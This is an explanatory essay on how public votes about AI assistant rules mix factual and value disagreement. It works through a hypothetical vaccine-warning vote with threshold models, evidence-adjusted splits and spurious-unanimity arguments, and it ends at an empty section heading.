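# Separating factual disagreement from value disagreement in public votes on AI behavior

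## Two kinds of disagreement in a public vote on AI behavior

Companies that build AI assistants like ChatGPT have to decide how those assistants should treat contested subjects, such as vaccines, war or economic policy. Since 2023, some companies and outside researchers have put such decisions to members of the public, who vote on proposed rules or judge sample answers and rarely all agree.

A *factual split* is a division of votes on a rule that comes from different beliefs about what is true or what would happen. A *value split* is a division that would remain if everyone held the same factual beliefs, because people want different things. One vote can easily contain both, and the tally does not show how much of each.

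In a hypothetical vote, a company asks a representative sample of adults about this statement: "When a parent asks about a new vaccine, the assistant should lead with a warning about serious side effects." Sixty percent support it and 40 percent oppose it. The supporters may have cast the same vote for different reasons. Some may think that the vaccine injures one child in a hundred, while others may know that the true figure is far lower and still believe that parents are entitled to hear the worst first.

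### How public input reaches a model

People usually contribute by voting on statements, ranking sample answers or writing criteria for a good answer. Developers then turn the results into written rules or training data.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a process for turning public opinion into written rules. They ran it three times with samples of the US public, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 people and cost roughly $10,000. In an online discussion, participants read background material, answered open questions and voted on whether they agreed with one another's answers. Participants could not read all of the several hundred answers, so software estimated from each person's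 votes how that person would have voted on the rest. The organizers selected the answers with the broadest support, and the language model GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from them. Doctors and other experts revised the draft, a second sample of the public criticized it, and a third, of about 1,000 people, voted on every clause. The vaccine guidelines won 78 percent support overall and 72 percent among Republicans, the least favorable group.

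To measure "broadest support", the organizers split participants by age, gender, religion, race and political party, and scored each answer by the lowest level of agreement it received in any group. An answer that 80 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans agreed with would score 50. This keeps out answers that please only one camp, but it doesn't keep out a mistake that every camp shares, because the score depends on how many people agree, not on why. Konya and colleagues were aware that common ground requires a shared picture of reality, which the public often lacks, and this is one reason the process begins with background material.

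A developer can write rules of this kind into a document that guides training. OpenAI has one, the Model Spec, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, open to revision in light of public feedback. At Anthropic, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) used public statements to write a "constitution" and then trained a model on it.

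Developers can also use rankings directly in training. In the standard method, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, they collect people's comparisons between answers and fit a *reward model* to the pooled judgments. This second program predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an answer, and developers then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. The two routes are sometimes combined. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked sample answers, and staff used the rankings to propose changes to the Model Spec. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published criteria that participants had rated or written. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list other stages at which the public could give its view: deciding whether to build a system at all, choosing the training data,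 labelling that data and choosing what to train for.

None of these routes separates beliefs from values by itself. A vote or ranking records what someone preferred, and the organizers learn why only if they ask.

### Overton, steerable and distributional responses

When the public is divided, a developer still has to choose how the model should respond. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three options that most later work has adopted. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

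An *Overton response* covers all the reasonable views. On the streets question, it would set out the cases for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A *steerable response* adopts a view that someone has requested. If someone told the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it would answer the streets question on that basis and keep to it.

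A *distributional response* matches the frequencies of views in a population. If 50 percent of residents wanted a broad expansion, 30 percent wanted exemptions and 20 percent wanted no change, the model asked many times would give those answers in the same proportions.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "reasonable" if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, and they allow for extra restrictions such as safety rules. They define a "correct" answer similarly, as one that somebody can conclusively verify or one with which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree. Under both definitions, either evidence or popularity is enough. This hardly matters for the streets question, but for a question about a vaccine it means that a false belief could enter the window just because many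 people hold it.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew the distinction behind factual and value disagreements in *Ethics and Language* (1944), and again in a short essay from the same period that opens his collection *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree *in belief* when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the matter there, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree *in attitude* when one favors something that the other opposes or favors less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and again neither will let it rest. Stevenson's example is a pair of friends who plan to have dinner together, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes.

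Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two medical researchers, who may both want to cure a certain disease but disagree about whether a proposed treatment would work. Or they may agree about what each of two treatments would cure but disagree about which disease should get the limited funding. More evidence about the treatments could end the first dispute but need not affect the second.

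Stevenson thought that most arguments about what people ought to do involve both kinds of disagreement. His main example is a wage dispute in which the union favors higher pay and the company opposes it. They may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, or about what the company can afford. But their attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. What the company paid fifty years ago is irrelevant because knowing it would change neither side's attitude. If the company comes to favor higher pay, the union will drop its point about living costs, even if the two sides never agree on the figures.

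Attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child no longer wants to touch a live coal after coming to believe that it burns. Every divided vote on a rule shows a disagreement in attitude, because some people favor the rule and others oppose it. A value split is the part of that disagreement that would remain if the voters came to share their beliefs. How much would remain in a given case is an empirical question. Stevenson thought it useful to assume that full agreement in belief would always bring agreement in attitude, since this prompts people to look for the facts on which they differ, but he thought the assumption had no proper foundation. People might still disagree in attitude because of differences in temperament, upbringing or social position, even if they knew the whole scientific truth.

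The distinction can be used for this purpose despite two objections to Stevenson. The first, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to the philosopher Michael Ridge, is that people can surely disagree without wanting to change each other's minds, or even knowing that the other exists. Survey respondents are in that position, but they still disagree in the sense that matters for a vote if their attitudes can't all be satisfied, as when half of them want a default behavior that the other half do not. The second objection is to Stevenson's larger theory that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers hold instead that they are beliefs, true or false like any others. Someone who takes that view can still separate beliefs about how often a vaccine causes harm from beliefs about what parents are owed.

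### What a voter may have in mind

Three different considerations could lead someone to support or oppose the vaccine statement.

One kind of disagreement is about facts, such as how often a vaccine causes serious side effects, how bad they are, and how dangerous the disease is to an unvaccinated child.

Another is a prediction of what the assistant's answer would cause. A supporter may expect parents who read the warning first to trust the rest of the answer more, while an opponent may expect many of them to stop reading there and skip the vaccine. These two could agree on every medical figure and still vote differently. Their disagreement is still factual, because a trial in which some parents saw the warning first and others saw it last could test their predictions. Developers make such predictions too. When OpenAI reviewed the changes that its participants' rankings suggested, it considered,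 among other things, whether looser rules could allow manipulation on a mass scale, a risk that the rankings could not show.

The third is a value. One voter puts a parent's right to decide, knowing all the risks, above nearly everything else, while another gives more weight to protecting the child, or other people's children, from the disease. They might agree about the side effects and the effect of the warning and still disagree.

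Some beliefs look like values because they are about what people want. In Stevenson's example, two people disagree about whether most voters will favor a tax. This is a disagreement in belief, even though it concerns attitudes, and they can settle it by counting. Similarly, a participant who supports the warning "because parents want to know" is making a claim about parents that a survey could show to be wrong. The participant may have no strong preference of their own.

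### Voting on a fact and voting on a handling rule

A *handling rule* is a rule for how an AI should treat a disputed question. In a dispute over a vaccine's safety, "The assistant should lead with a warning about serious side effects" is a handling rule, whereas "The vaccine often causes serious side effects" is an answer to the question itself. If 60 percent of the public vote for the answer, we learn how many people believe it but little about the vaccine. A vote for the handling rule counts differently, because the public can reasonably claim a say in how a widely used assistant behaves.

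In practice, public votes mix the two kinds of disagreement. Konya and colleagues asked participants how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when doctors have reached no consensus or there is widespread debate. One screen of their results shows eleven responses, each with an estimated agreement of 55 percent among 273 people. Ten are rules for the AI, ranging from relying heavily on bodies such as the World Health Organization to avoiding the subject altogether. The other is a statement about vaccines that gives the AI no instruction: nobody should take the vaccine until there have been proper studies in humans, because animals respond differently. Whether such studies exist is a matter of record, but the software scored this response in the same way as the others.

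People who disagree about the facts can often support the same handling rule, because the rule can leave the factual question open until someone looks at the evidence. In the final vaccine guidelines, 86 percent of the larger sample backed a clause that has the assistant answer questions about vaccine safety objectively, with data from trusted sources, and 83 percent backed one that has it explain clinical trials and regulatory approval. Someone who fears the vaccine and someone who doesn't could both vote for the safety clause, each expecting the data to support their view. Hitzig and colleagues collected a similar criterion, that an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way.

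The statement about the vaccine warning fixes how the answer begins regardless of what the trials have found, so voters have to estimate the danger for themselves.

### When a model copies the split

Suppose some of the 60 percent support the warning because they greatly overestimate how often the vaccine harms children. If one in three supporters would change sides on learning the true rate, the vote would be 40 to 60 against the warning. A developer who copies the original result into the model's answers also copies the overestimate, whichever response type the model uses.

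An assistant built to give distributional responses would open with the warning in about six conversations out of ten. Chance would determine which answer a particular parent got, and the odds would partly reflect other people's mistakes about medicine. An Overton response might present "serious harm is common" as one of the reasonable views because many people hold it. A steerable response in the voice of a cautious parent could adopt only that parent's priorities or also the wrong figure, and the vote can't be used to tell which is right. Standard training on pooled comparisons pushes the model toward whichever answer scores higher, so a 60 percent majority could determine the answer in nearly every conversation.

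A parent who asks an AI about a vaccine wants facts about the vaccine, and the distribution of public opinion is a poor substitute. Reproducing the split in a vote also does little for the voters who were mistaken. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want an AI that gets its facts right, but when they judge particular answers, they tend to reward whatever feels right given what they already believe. A model trained on those judgments repeats the misconception and fails to reflect the stated wish for accuracy. It may also entrench the error, since falsehoods can feel truer with repetition.

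Some of the 40 percent may also be mistaken. They may believe that an approved vaccine cannot cause serious harm, and better information might turn them into supporters. But it would be wrong to treat the whole division as ignorance and hand the question to doctors. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible, and notes that people can disagree about which facts matter as well as about what the facts are. For example, two parents may both accept that the vaccine seriously injures one child in a million, but one thinks that is too rare to mention first, while the other would want to hear it before anything else.

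## How beliefs and values combine into one vote

Someone voting on the vaccine warning has to judge the probability of serious harm, *p*, and the threshold, *t*, above which that probability would justify a warning. The voter supports the warning if *p* is greater than *t*. Beliefs determine *p* and values largely determine *t*, but the vote shows only which of the two is larger.

### Where the threshold comes from

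The assistant can make two mistakes. It can leave out a warning that the parents of a harmed child needed, or it can lead with a needless one, which may scare parents off a useful vaccine. Let *a* be how bad the voter considers a missing warning and *b* how bad a needless one. Leaving the warning out has an expected cost of *p* × *a*, and leading with it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b*. The warning is the better choice when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

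*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the threshold *t*. A voter who considers a missing warning 99 times as bad as a needless one has a threshold of 0.01 and wants the warning even if harm is very unlikely. A voter who considers it four times as bad has a threshold of 0.2.

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With *a* for *B* and *b* for *H*, this equals *b*/(*a* + *b*). Thresholds in medicine vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very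 probable, because it can kill and needs quick treatment, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

People don't usually do this calculation, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often violate the theory behind it. But we can still separate beliefs from values in a vote as long as each person has some cutoff, whether or not it equals *b*/(*a* + *b*).

A more serious complication is that the threshold also depends on facts. In a more detailed version of the formula, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate it from the harms of the treatment and the disease, how much of the disease's harm the treatment prevents, and the weight the patient gives to the treatment's harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 percent of patients and halves a 20 percent risk of serious complications from the disease. A patient who weighs both kinds of harm equally should take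 the drug if the chance of having the disease is above 10 percent. If the drug's harms count double for the patient, the threshold is 20 percent. Only the weight is a value judgment, and clinical trials can supply the rest. Similarly, *b* in the vaccine vote depends partly on how many parents a needless warning would put off. For simplicity, assume for now that the voters agree on that number.

### Votes with several expected consequences

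A voter may expect a rule to have many consequences. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed a formula for this, known as the expectancy-value model, in which a person's attitude to an action is a sum:

attitude = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

Each *p* is how likely the person thinks a consequence is, and each *e* is how good or bad they consider it. The threshold model is the case with two consequences. A vote for the warning has probability *p* of providing a needed warning, worth *a*, and probability 1 − *p* of providing a needless one, worth −*b*. The sum is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*.

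La Barbera and Ajzen (2020), in *Understanding Support for European Integration Across Generations*, applied the formula to a political vote. They asked 100 people in Italy what they thought would follow from voting for closer integration of the European Union. The six most common answers included more jobs and a loss of national identity. Then 441 other people rated how likely each consequence was and, separately, how good or bad it would be. The researchers multiplied each pair of ratings and added up the products.

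They also measured whether people felt that others expected them to vote for integration, and how easy or difficult people found it to vote that way. Neither influence is a belief about consequences or an evaluation of them. Perceived ease or difficulty affected voting intentions in every age group, while attitude affected them among the older participants. So some of the division in a real vote may come from influences that the threshold model leaves out.

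When researchers multiply ratings, the results can depend on how they number the answer scale, as *Factors underlying Dutch farmers' intentions to adapt their agronomic management* warns. Suppose someone considers a loss of national identity from integration extremely bad. If evaluations run from 1 to 7, this person's score rises from 1 to 7 as their likelihood rating goes from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), as if expecting the loss made integration more attractive. If evaluations run from −3 to 3, the score falls from −3 to −21. Probabilities and cost ratios avoid this problem because their zero points are not arbitrary.

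### Taking apart a vote of 60 to 40

Suppose the best evidence puts the probability of serious harm at 0.02. This figure keeps the arithmetic easy, and vaccines in routine use are far safer. Informed voters believe the correct probability, while alarmed voters believe it is 0.4. Cautious voters have a threshold of 0.01, and relaxed voters have a threshold of 0.2. The table shows how each group actually votes, and how it would vote if everyone had the correct belief, the relaxed threshold, or both.

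| Group | Share of voters | *p* | *t* | Actual vote | If *p* = 0.02 | If *t* = 0.2 | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, cautious | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 | For | For | Against | Against |
| Informed, relaxed | 40% | 0.02 | 0.2 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Alarmed, cautious | 10% | 0.4 | 0.01 | For | For | For | Against |
| Alarmed, relaxed | 30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | For | Against | For | Against |
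| **Total support** | | | | **60%** | **30%** | **40%** | **0%** |

If everyone learned the true figure and kept their own threshold, support for the warning would fall from 60 percent to 30 percent, with 70 percent against. This is the *evidence-adjusted split*, an estimate of how people would vote with their own values and the best-supported factual beliefs. Researchers can estimate it for real populations, for instance by giving people the facts and asking them again, and a developer could then use it in place of the raw vote.

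The adjusted split depends on the evidence, but not always on the exact probability. Any shared belief between 0.01 and 0.2 would give the same 30 percent. At 0.005, nobody would support the warning, and at 0.4, everyone would. Scientific uncertainty therefore matters most when the plausible range of probabilities includes a threshold that many voters share.

The 60 percent support for the warning cannot be fully divided into a share from beliefs and a share from values. Correcting everyone's beliefs alone removes 30 points of support, and giving everyone the relaxed threshold alone removes 20, but making both changes removes all 60. The extra 10 points come from voters who are both alarmed and cautious. Either trait is enough for them to support the warning, so changing only one does not change their vote.

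One way to divide the overlap is to average over the order of the changes, a game theory method named after Lloyd Shapley. If beliefs change before thresholds, support goes from 60 to 30 to 0, so each change removes 30 points. If thresholds change before beliefs, support goes from 60 to 40 to 0, so thresholds account for 20 points and beliefs for 40. The averages are 35 points for belief and 25 for value. The method splits the 10 overlapping points equally by convention, not because of anything discovered about those voters.

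The shares also depend on the threshold chosen for comparison. If everyone had the cautious threshold of 0.01, support would rise to 100 percent whether or not beliefs changed, and the same averaging would attribute a fall of 15 points to beliefs and a rise of 55 to values. No threshold is neutral, because evidence can establish a correct *p* but not a correct *t*. The evidence-adjusted split avoids this problem because it leaves everyone's threshold unchanged.

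All the mistaken voters in this example overestimate the harm. In another population, some cautious people might oppose the warning because they believe the probability is only 0.001. Learning the true figure would make them support it, and if equally many supporters switched the other way, the total would stay the same. A small gap between the raw and adjusted votes therefore doesn't prove that voters were well informed.

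### Why votes alone are not enough

The same 60 to 40 result can come from a population that disagrees only about values or only about facts.

| Population | Beliefs | Thresholds | Vote | Evidence-adjusted split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by both | 60% believe 0.02, 40% believe 0.4 | 30% at 0.01, 70% at 0.2 | 60 to 40 | 30 to 70 |
| Divided only by values | Everyone believes 0.02 | 60% at 0.01, 40% at 0.2 | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
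| Divided only by beliefs | 40% believe 0.02, 60% believe 0.4 | Everyone at 0.2 | 60 to 40 | 0 to 100 |

Any method that uses only the tally must give the same answer for all three populations, but the correct answers are 30, 60 and 0 percent. A bigger sample would make the tally more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

The argument holds for any yes-or-no vote. Voters who all hold the same belief can produce any result if supporters have thresholds below that belief and opponents have thresholds above it, in which case they disagree only about values. The same result can come from voters who share one threshold but disagree about the facts, with supporters' beliefs above the threshold and opponents' beliefs below it. Breaking the vote down by age or party doesn't show which kind of disagreement produced it, because both explanations can be constructed voter by voter. Adding more statements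 doesn't show this either if people's beliefs and thresholds can differ from one statement to the next.

Choices can reveal beliefs if there are enough of the right kind. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains the statistician Leonard Savage's proof that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities. But Savage assumed preferences among a vast range of prospects. These would include cash bets on whether the vaccine causes harm, which would reveal how likely the person thinks harm is, regardless of what they think parents are owed. A consultation that collects one vote per rule doesn't collect these preferences, so the organizers have to ask about beliefs or values separately.

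### Agreement for opposite reasons

Agreement can hide the same mixture of beliefs and values as division. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each believes he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning. At 85 percent, the expected value of fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, slightly better than not fighting. The threshold formula gives the same answer, since a man who fears losing five times as much as he wants to win should fight if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

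The two duelists can't both be right, since their true chances of winning add up to 100 percent. They want opposite outcomes and hold contradictory beliefs, and these disagreements cancel out, so both men favor the duel. This is called *spurious agreement*. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does, and would therefore have society favor the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, though they do not claim that it would be wrong to let the men fight.

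The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had made the general argument in 1997, in a paper published much later as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argued that a preference alone doesn't give an outsider a reason to build anything. The outsider has to consider people's reasons, and here they conflict, so an international organization shouldn't use the unanimous support to justify the bridge, though it might have other good grounds for building it.

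A vote on an AI rule could have the same structure. Suppose one group wants more children vaccinated and thinks an early warning is 60 percent likely to build trust and raise vaccination rates. Another group wants fewer children vaccinated and thinks the warning is 60 percent likely to lower them. Each group values the change it wants at 20, the opposite change at −10 and no warning at 0. These figures come from an abstract example by Mongin and Pivato. Each group expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from the warning, so everyone votes for it. If a trial then convinced both groups that the warning was 90 percent likely to raise vaccination rates, it would be worth 17 to the group that wants more vaccination and −7 to the other, and the groups would now disagree about the warning because of their values.

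Researchers disagree about which agreements to discount. Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to options whose possible outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities, which excludes both the duel and the vaccine warning. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker test, in which agreement counts if everyone would still have the same preference under some shared belief. The duel fails this test because no single estimate gives both men more than a 5/6 chance of winning. The warning passes because it would be worth 5 to each group if both thought a rise and a fall equally likely.

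Passing the weaker test isn't quite enough for a consultation. It shows that people could agree if they shared a certain belief, but the evidence may support a different one, as it did after the trial. The evidence-adjusted split is a more direct check because it shows whether people would still agree if they all held the belief that the evidence best supports.

### Why facts and values are hard to combine fairly

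One way to decide a vote is to combine everyone's beliefs into one estimate of the facts, combine everyone's values into one set of priorities, and choose the rule that does best by both. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that the only such procedures that meet three seemingly harmless conditions are dictatorial, meaning that they take the group's beliefs from one member. The first condition is that the group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The second is that if all members hold the same belief, the group must hold it too. The third is that the group must never choose an option if every member prefers another.

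If the group gives the two men's values equal weight, either result of the duel is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, and calling it off is worth 0. The group will therefore reject the duel whatever it believes about who would win, which conflicts with both men's wish to fight. According to Mongin and Pivato, any proof of the impossibility has to use a case of spurious agreement.

Despite the theorem, a developer can still treat facts and values separately, but must then sometimes overrule a unanimous vote. That seems acceptable if the agreement is spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that under their restricted condition, society can combine beliefs with one weighted sum and values with another.

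Averaging the public's beliefs can still give a badly wrong result. In the four-group example, suppose the alarmed voters believed 0.5 instead of 0.4. The votes would be the same, but the average belief would be 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.212, which is above everyone's threshold. If everyone adopted this average, support for the warning would be 100 percent, compared with 30 percent under the true figure.

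Averaging can also lose information that people hold separately. Mongin and Pivato describe a case that fits a medical vote. Suppose there are three possible explanations for a test result, with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent, and a drug is dangerous only under the second. One group learns that the third explanation is false, and another learns that the first is false. Each group is now 96 percent sure that the drug is safe, and both oppose a warning. They agree about the probability of danger, so their vote stands even under the restricted condition. But their combined information rules out both explanations under which the drug is safe, so the drug must be dangerous. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection, that the condition can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their information.

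Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues for combining beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. This gives the right answer in the drug example, because each group assigns zero probability to an explanation it has ruled out, and zero times anything is zero. But no formula can add evidence that none of the participants have. If they all believed the vaccine harms 40 percent of children, any sensible average would be 40 percent.

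The evidence-adjusted split takes its beliefs from the best available research instead. Economists call a related approach *ex post*, because it respects people's preferences about outcomes but not their predictions of which outcome will occur. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who argue that a "consequence" is never final. A missing warning is bad because of what may follow, such as delayed treatment or lost trust in doctors, and people can disagree about how likely those are. Describing an outcome in more detail may thus turn part of what looked like a value into a prediction. An adjusted split should come with a list of the beliefs the researchers corrected, because correcting other beliefs might change the split again.

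### Consultations that search for consensus

Work on AI often treats unanimity as the easy case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common argument in which an AI must at least prefer whatever all humans prefer. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob, who is 90 percent sure that it is green. Neither cares about the color. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Both would rather have the robot give the whole cake to whoever is right about the color, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this and only 20 from sharing. Critch and Russell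 proved that an AI that never passes up an option its users would all prefer must give more weight over time to the users whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If an AI served the public this way, people who were wrong about vaccines would also lose some of their say over what parents are owed.

Public consultations are vulnerable to spurious agreement because their organizers look for agreement and usually don't check the reasons for it. Opposite predictions can raise a proposal's score in Konya and colleagues' process as easily as shared values can. Mongin showed that if two people's probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many possible options that both would favor for opposite reasons. This result doesn't show how often such agreement occurs in real consultations, but a search through hundreds of proposals could well find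 some. Vague proposals are especially risky because each voter can predict differently what the assistant will do.

Still, people's agreement can count even if their reasons differ. Mongin took a stricter view and gave no weight to agreement for opposite reasons, even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each wants its preferred effect enough to accept the other. Mongin's view seems too strict for a vote on an AI rule. People who know what the rule will do and still want it have made a compromise, and no new fact about its effects would give them reason to regret it.

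Mongin also distinguished preferences from political decisions. If everyone elects the same president for opposite tactical reasons, the president still has a democratic mandate. Mongin thought spurious unanimity was probably a problem for democracy too, but not one that called democracy into question. A binding public vote on AI rules could have similar authority. That authority is harder to claim for the consultations that companies and researchers have run so far, where experts or staff revise the results and so need to know why people agreed.

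Asking supporters what they expect a rule to do, and whether they would still want it if the opposite happened, can show whether their agreement is genuine. For example, someone who fears a vaccine and someone who trusts it may both have backed Konya and colleagues' clause on answering safety questions with data. If both would want parents to see the data even when it went against them, their agreement is genuine. If each wants the data shown only because they expect it to prove them right, their agreement rests on opposite predictions, like Alice and Bob's, and one of them will want to change the rule when the results come in.

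## Claims that mix fact and value

Asking people separately about facts and values only works if the two can be separated. Several philosophers have argued that they can't be cleanly separated, and the wording of many proposals seems to support this view. "This vaccine is safe" is a *mixed claim*, because someone who says it is both describing what the vaccine does and approving of it. Someone who votes against the statement may think the vaccine injures more children than officials admit, or may accept the official figure and consider it too high.

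### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call words like "good", "wrong" and "ought" *thin*, because they judge something while hardly describing it. *Thick* words both judge and describe. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* is "selfish". Calling an act selfish means that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's, and it normally also conveys that the act is bad. Many words that come up in votes on AI are thick too, including "safe", "biased" and "harmful".

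The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used thick words to argue against a strict separation of facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) accepts a distinction that people draw for a particular purpose, and which may not fit every case. He objects to a *dichotomy*, which puts every meaningful statement on one side or the other and treats the sorting as all-important.

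Putnam's main example is "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was cruel may simply be describing the reign. But a parent who says that a teacher is very cruel has already criticized the teacher, and can't add "and a very good teacher" without some explanation. Putnam argues that "cruel" doesn't just mean "causes deep suffering" with disapproval added, because that description picks out the wrong acts. Before anesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain and usually weren't cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To know which acts count, a person has to understand, at least in imagination, why people condemn cruelty. The philosopher John McDowell argued similarly that an outsider who didn't grasp the point of a moral word couldn't predict which new cases its users would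 apply it to.

Even if McDowell is right about the outsider, description and judgment may still be separable. In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka define a courageous act as one in which a person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and which is good for that reason. Applying this definition requires deciding which goals are good, so the outsider would still fail, but the definition keeps description and judgment separate. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction between facts and values on other grounds but doubts that thick words refute it. Philosophers still dispute whether every thick word has a definition like Elstein and Hurka's.

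A public consultation can separate factual from value disagreement about cruelty without defining the word. Suppose a proposed rule would have the assistant refuse to write cruel jokes about real people. The organizers could show voters twenty jokes and ask, for each, how the target would probably react and whether the assistant should write it. The first answer is a prediction and the second is a preference. Twenty jokes wouldn't cover everything people might call cruel, but they would show whether people who disagree about the rule also expect different reactions.

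Putnam also worried that people say "that's a value judgment" to end a discussion. Even if values can't be true or false, people can give reasons for them and change their minds about them. Organizers who find that voters disagree about values shouldn't assume that the voters have nothing left to discuss.

### Taking "safe" apart

"Safe" is easier to separate into fact and value than "cruel". Calling a vaccine safe roughly means that its rate of harm is below the level the speaker finds acceptable. That rate and that level are the probability *p* and the threshold *t* from the vaccine vote. McDowell's outsider would have trouble with this word too, because knowing every injury rate wouldn't let them predict which vaccines people would call safe. If they also knew which risks people accept, they could predict this fairly well.

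### How much evidence is enough

Even a claim about the rate of harm may depend partly on values. Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

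If passing a dangerous batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, then by the threshold formula, inspectors should pass a batch only if the probability that it is harmless exceeds 999/(999 + 1), or 99.9 percent. If passing a bad batch of buckles is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 90 percent. Inspectors who are 95 percent sure that each batch is good should therefore pass the buckles and reject the drug.

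Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do about it, because reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack this argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, because these scientists can't avoid value judgments for practical reasons. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also concede that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

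Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, found such trade-offs in the data themselves. *Douglas on choices and values in science* describes one of her cases, in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Over 14 years, three groups evaluated the slides and got different results because they had different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look less dangerous than it is, while a loose one counts some noncancerous lesions as cancer and makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is. Even a count of tumors can therefore depend on which of these errors the evaluator would rather risk.

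The count is still a matter of fact. Researchers can publish the results under each standard, and organizers can check whether the choice of standard affects the vote. In the four-group example, support for the warning would be the same under a strict or a loose count of injuries unless some voters' threshold lay between the two counts. In that case, the organizers should report both results.

### The choices inside a crime figure

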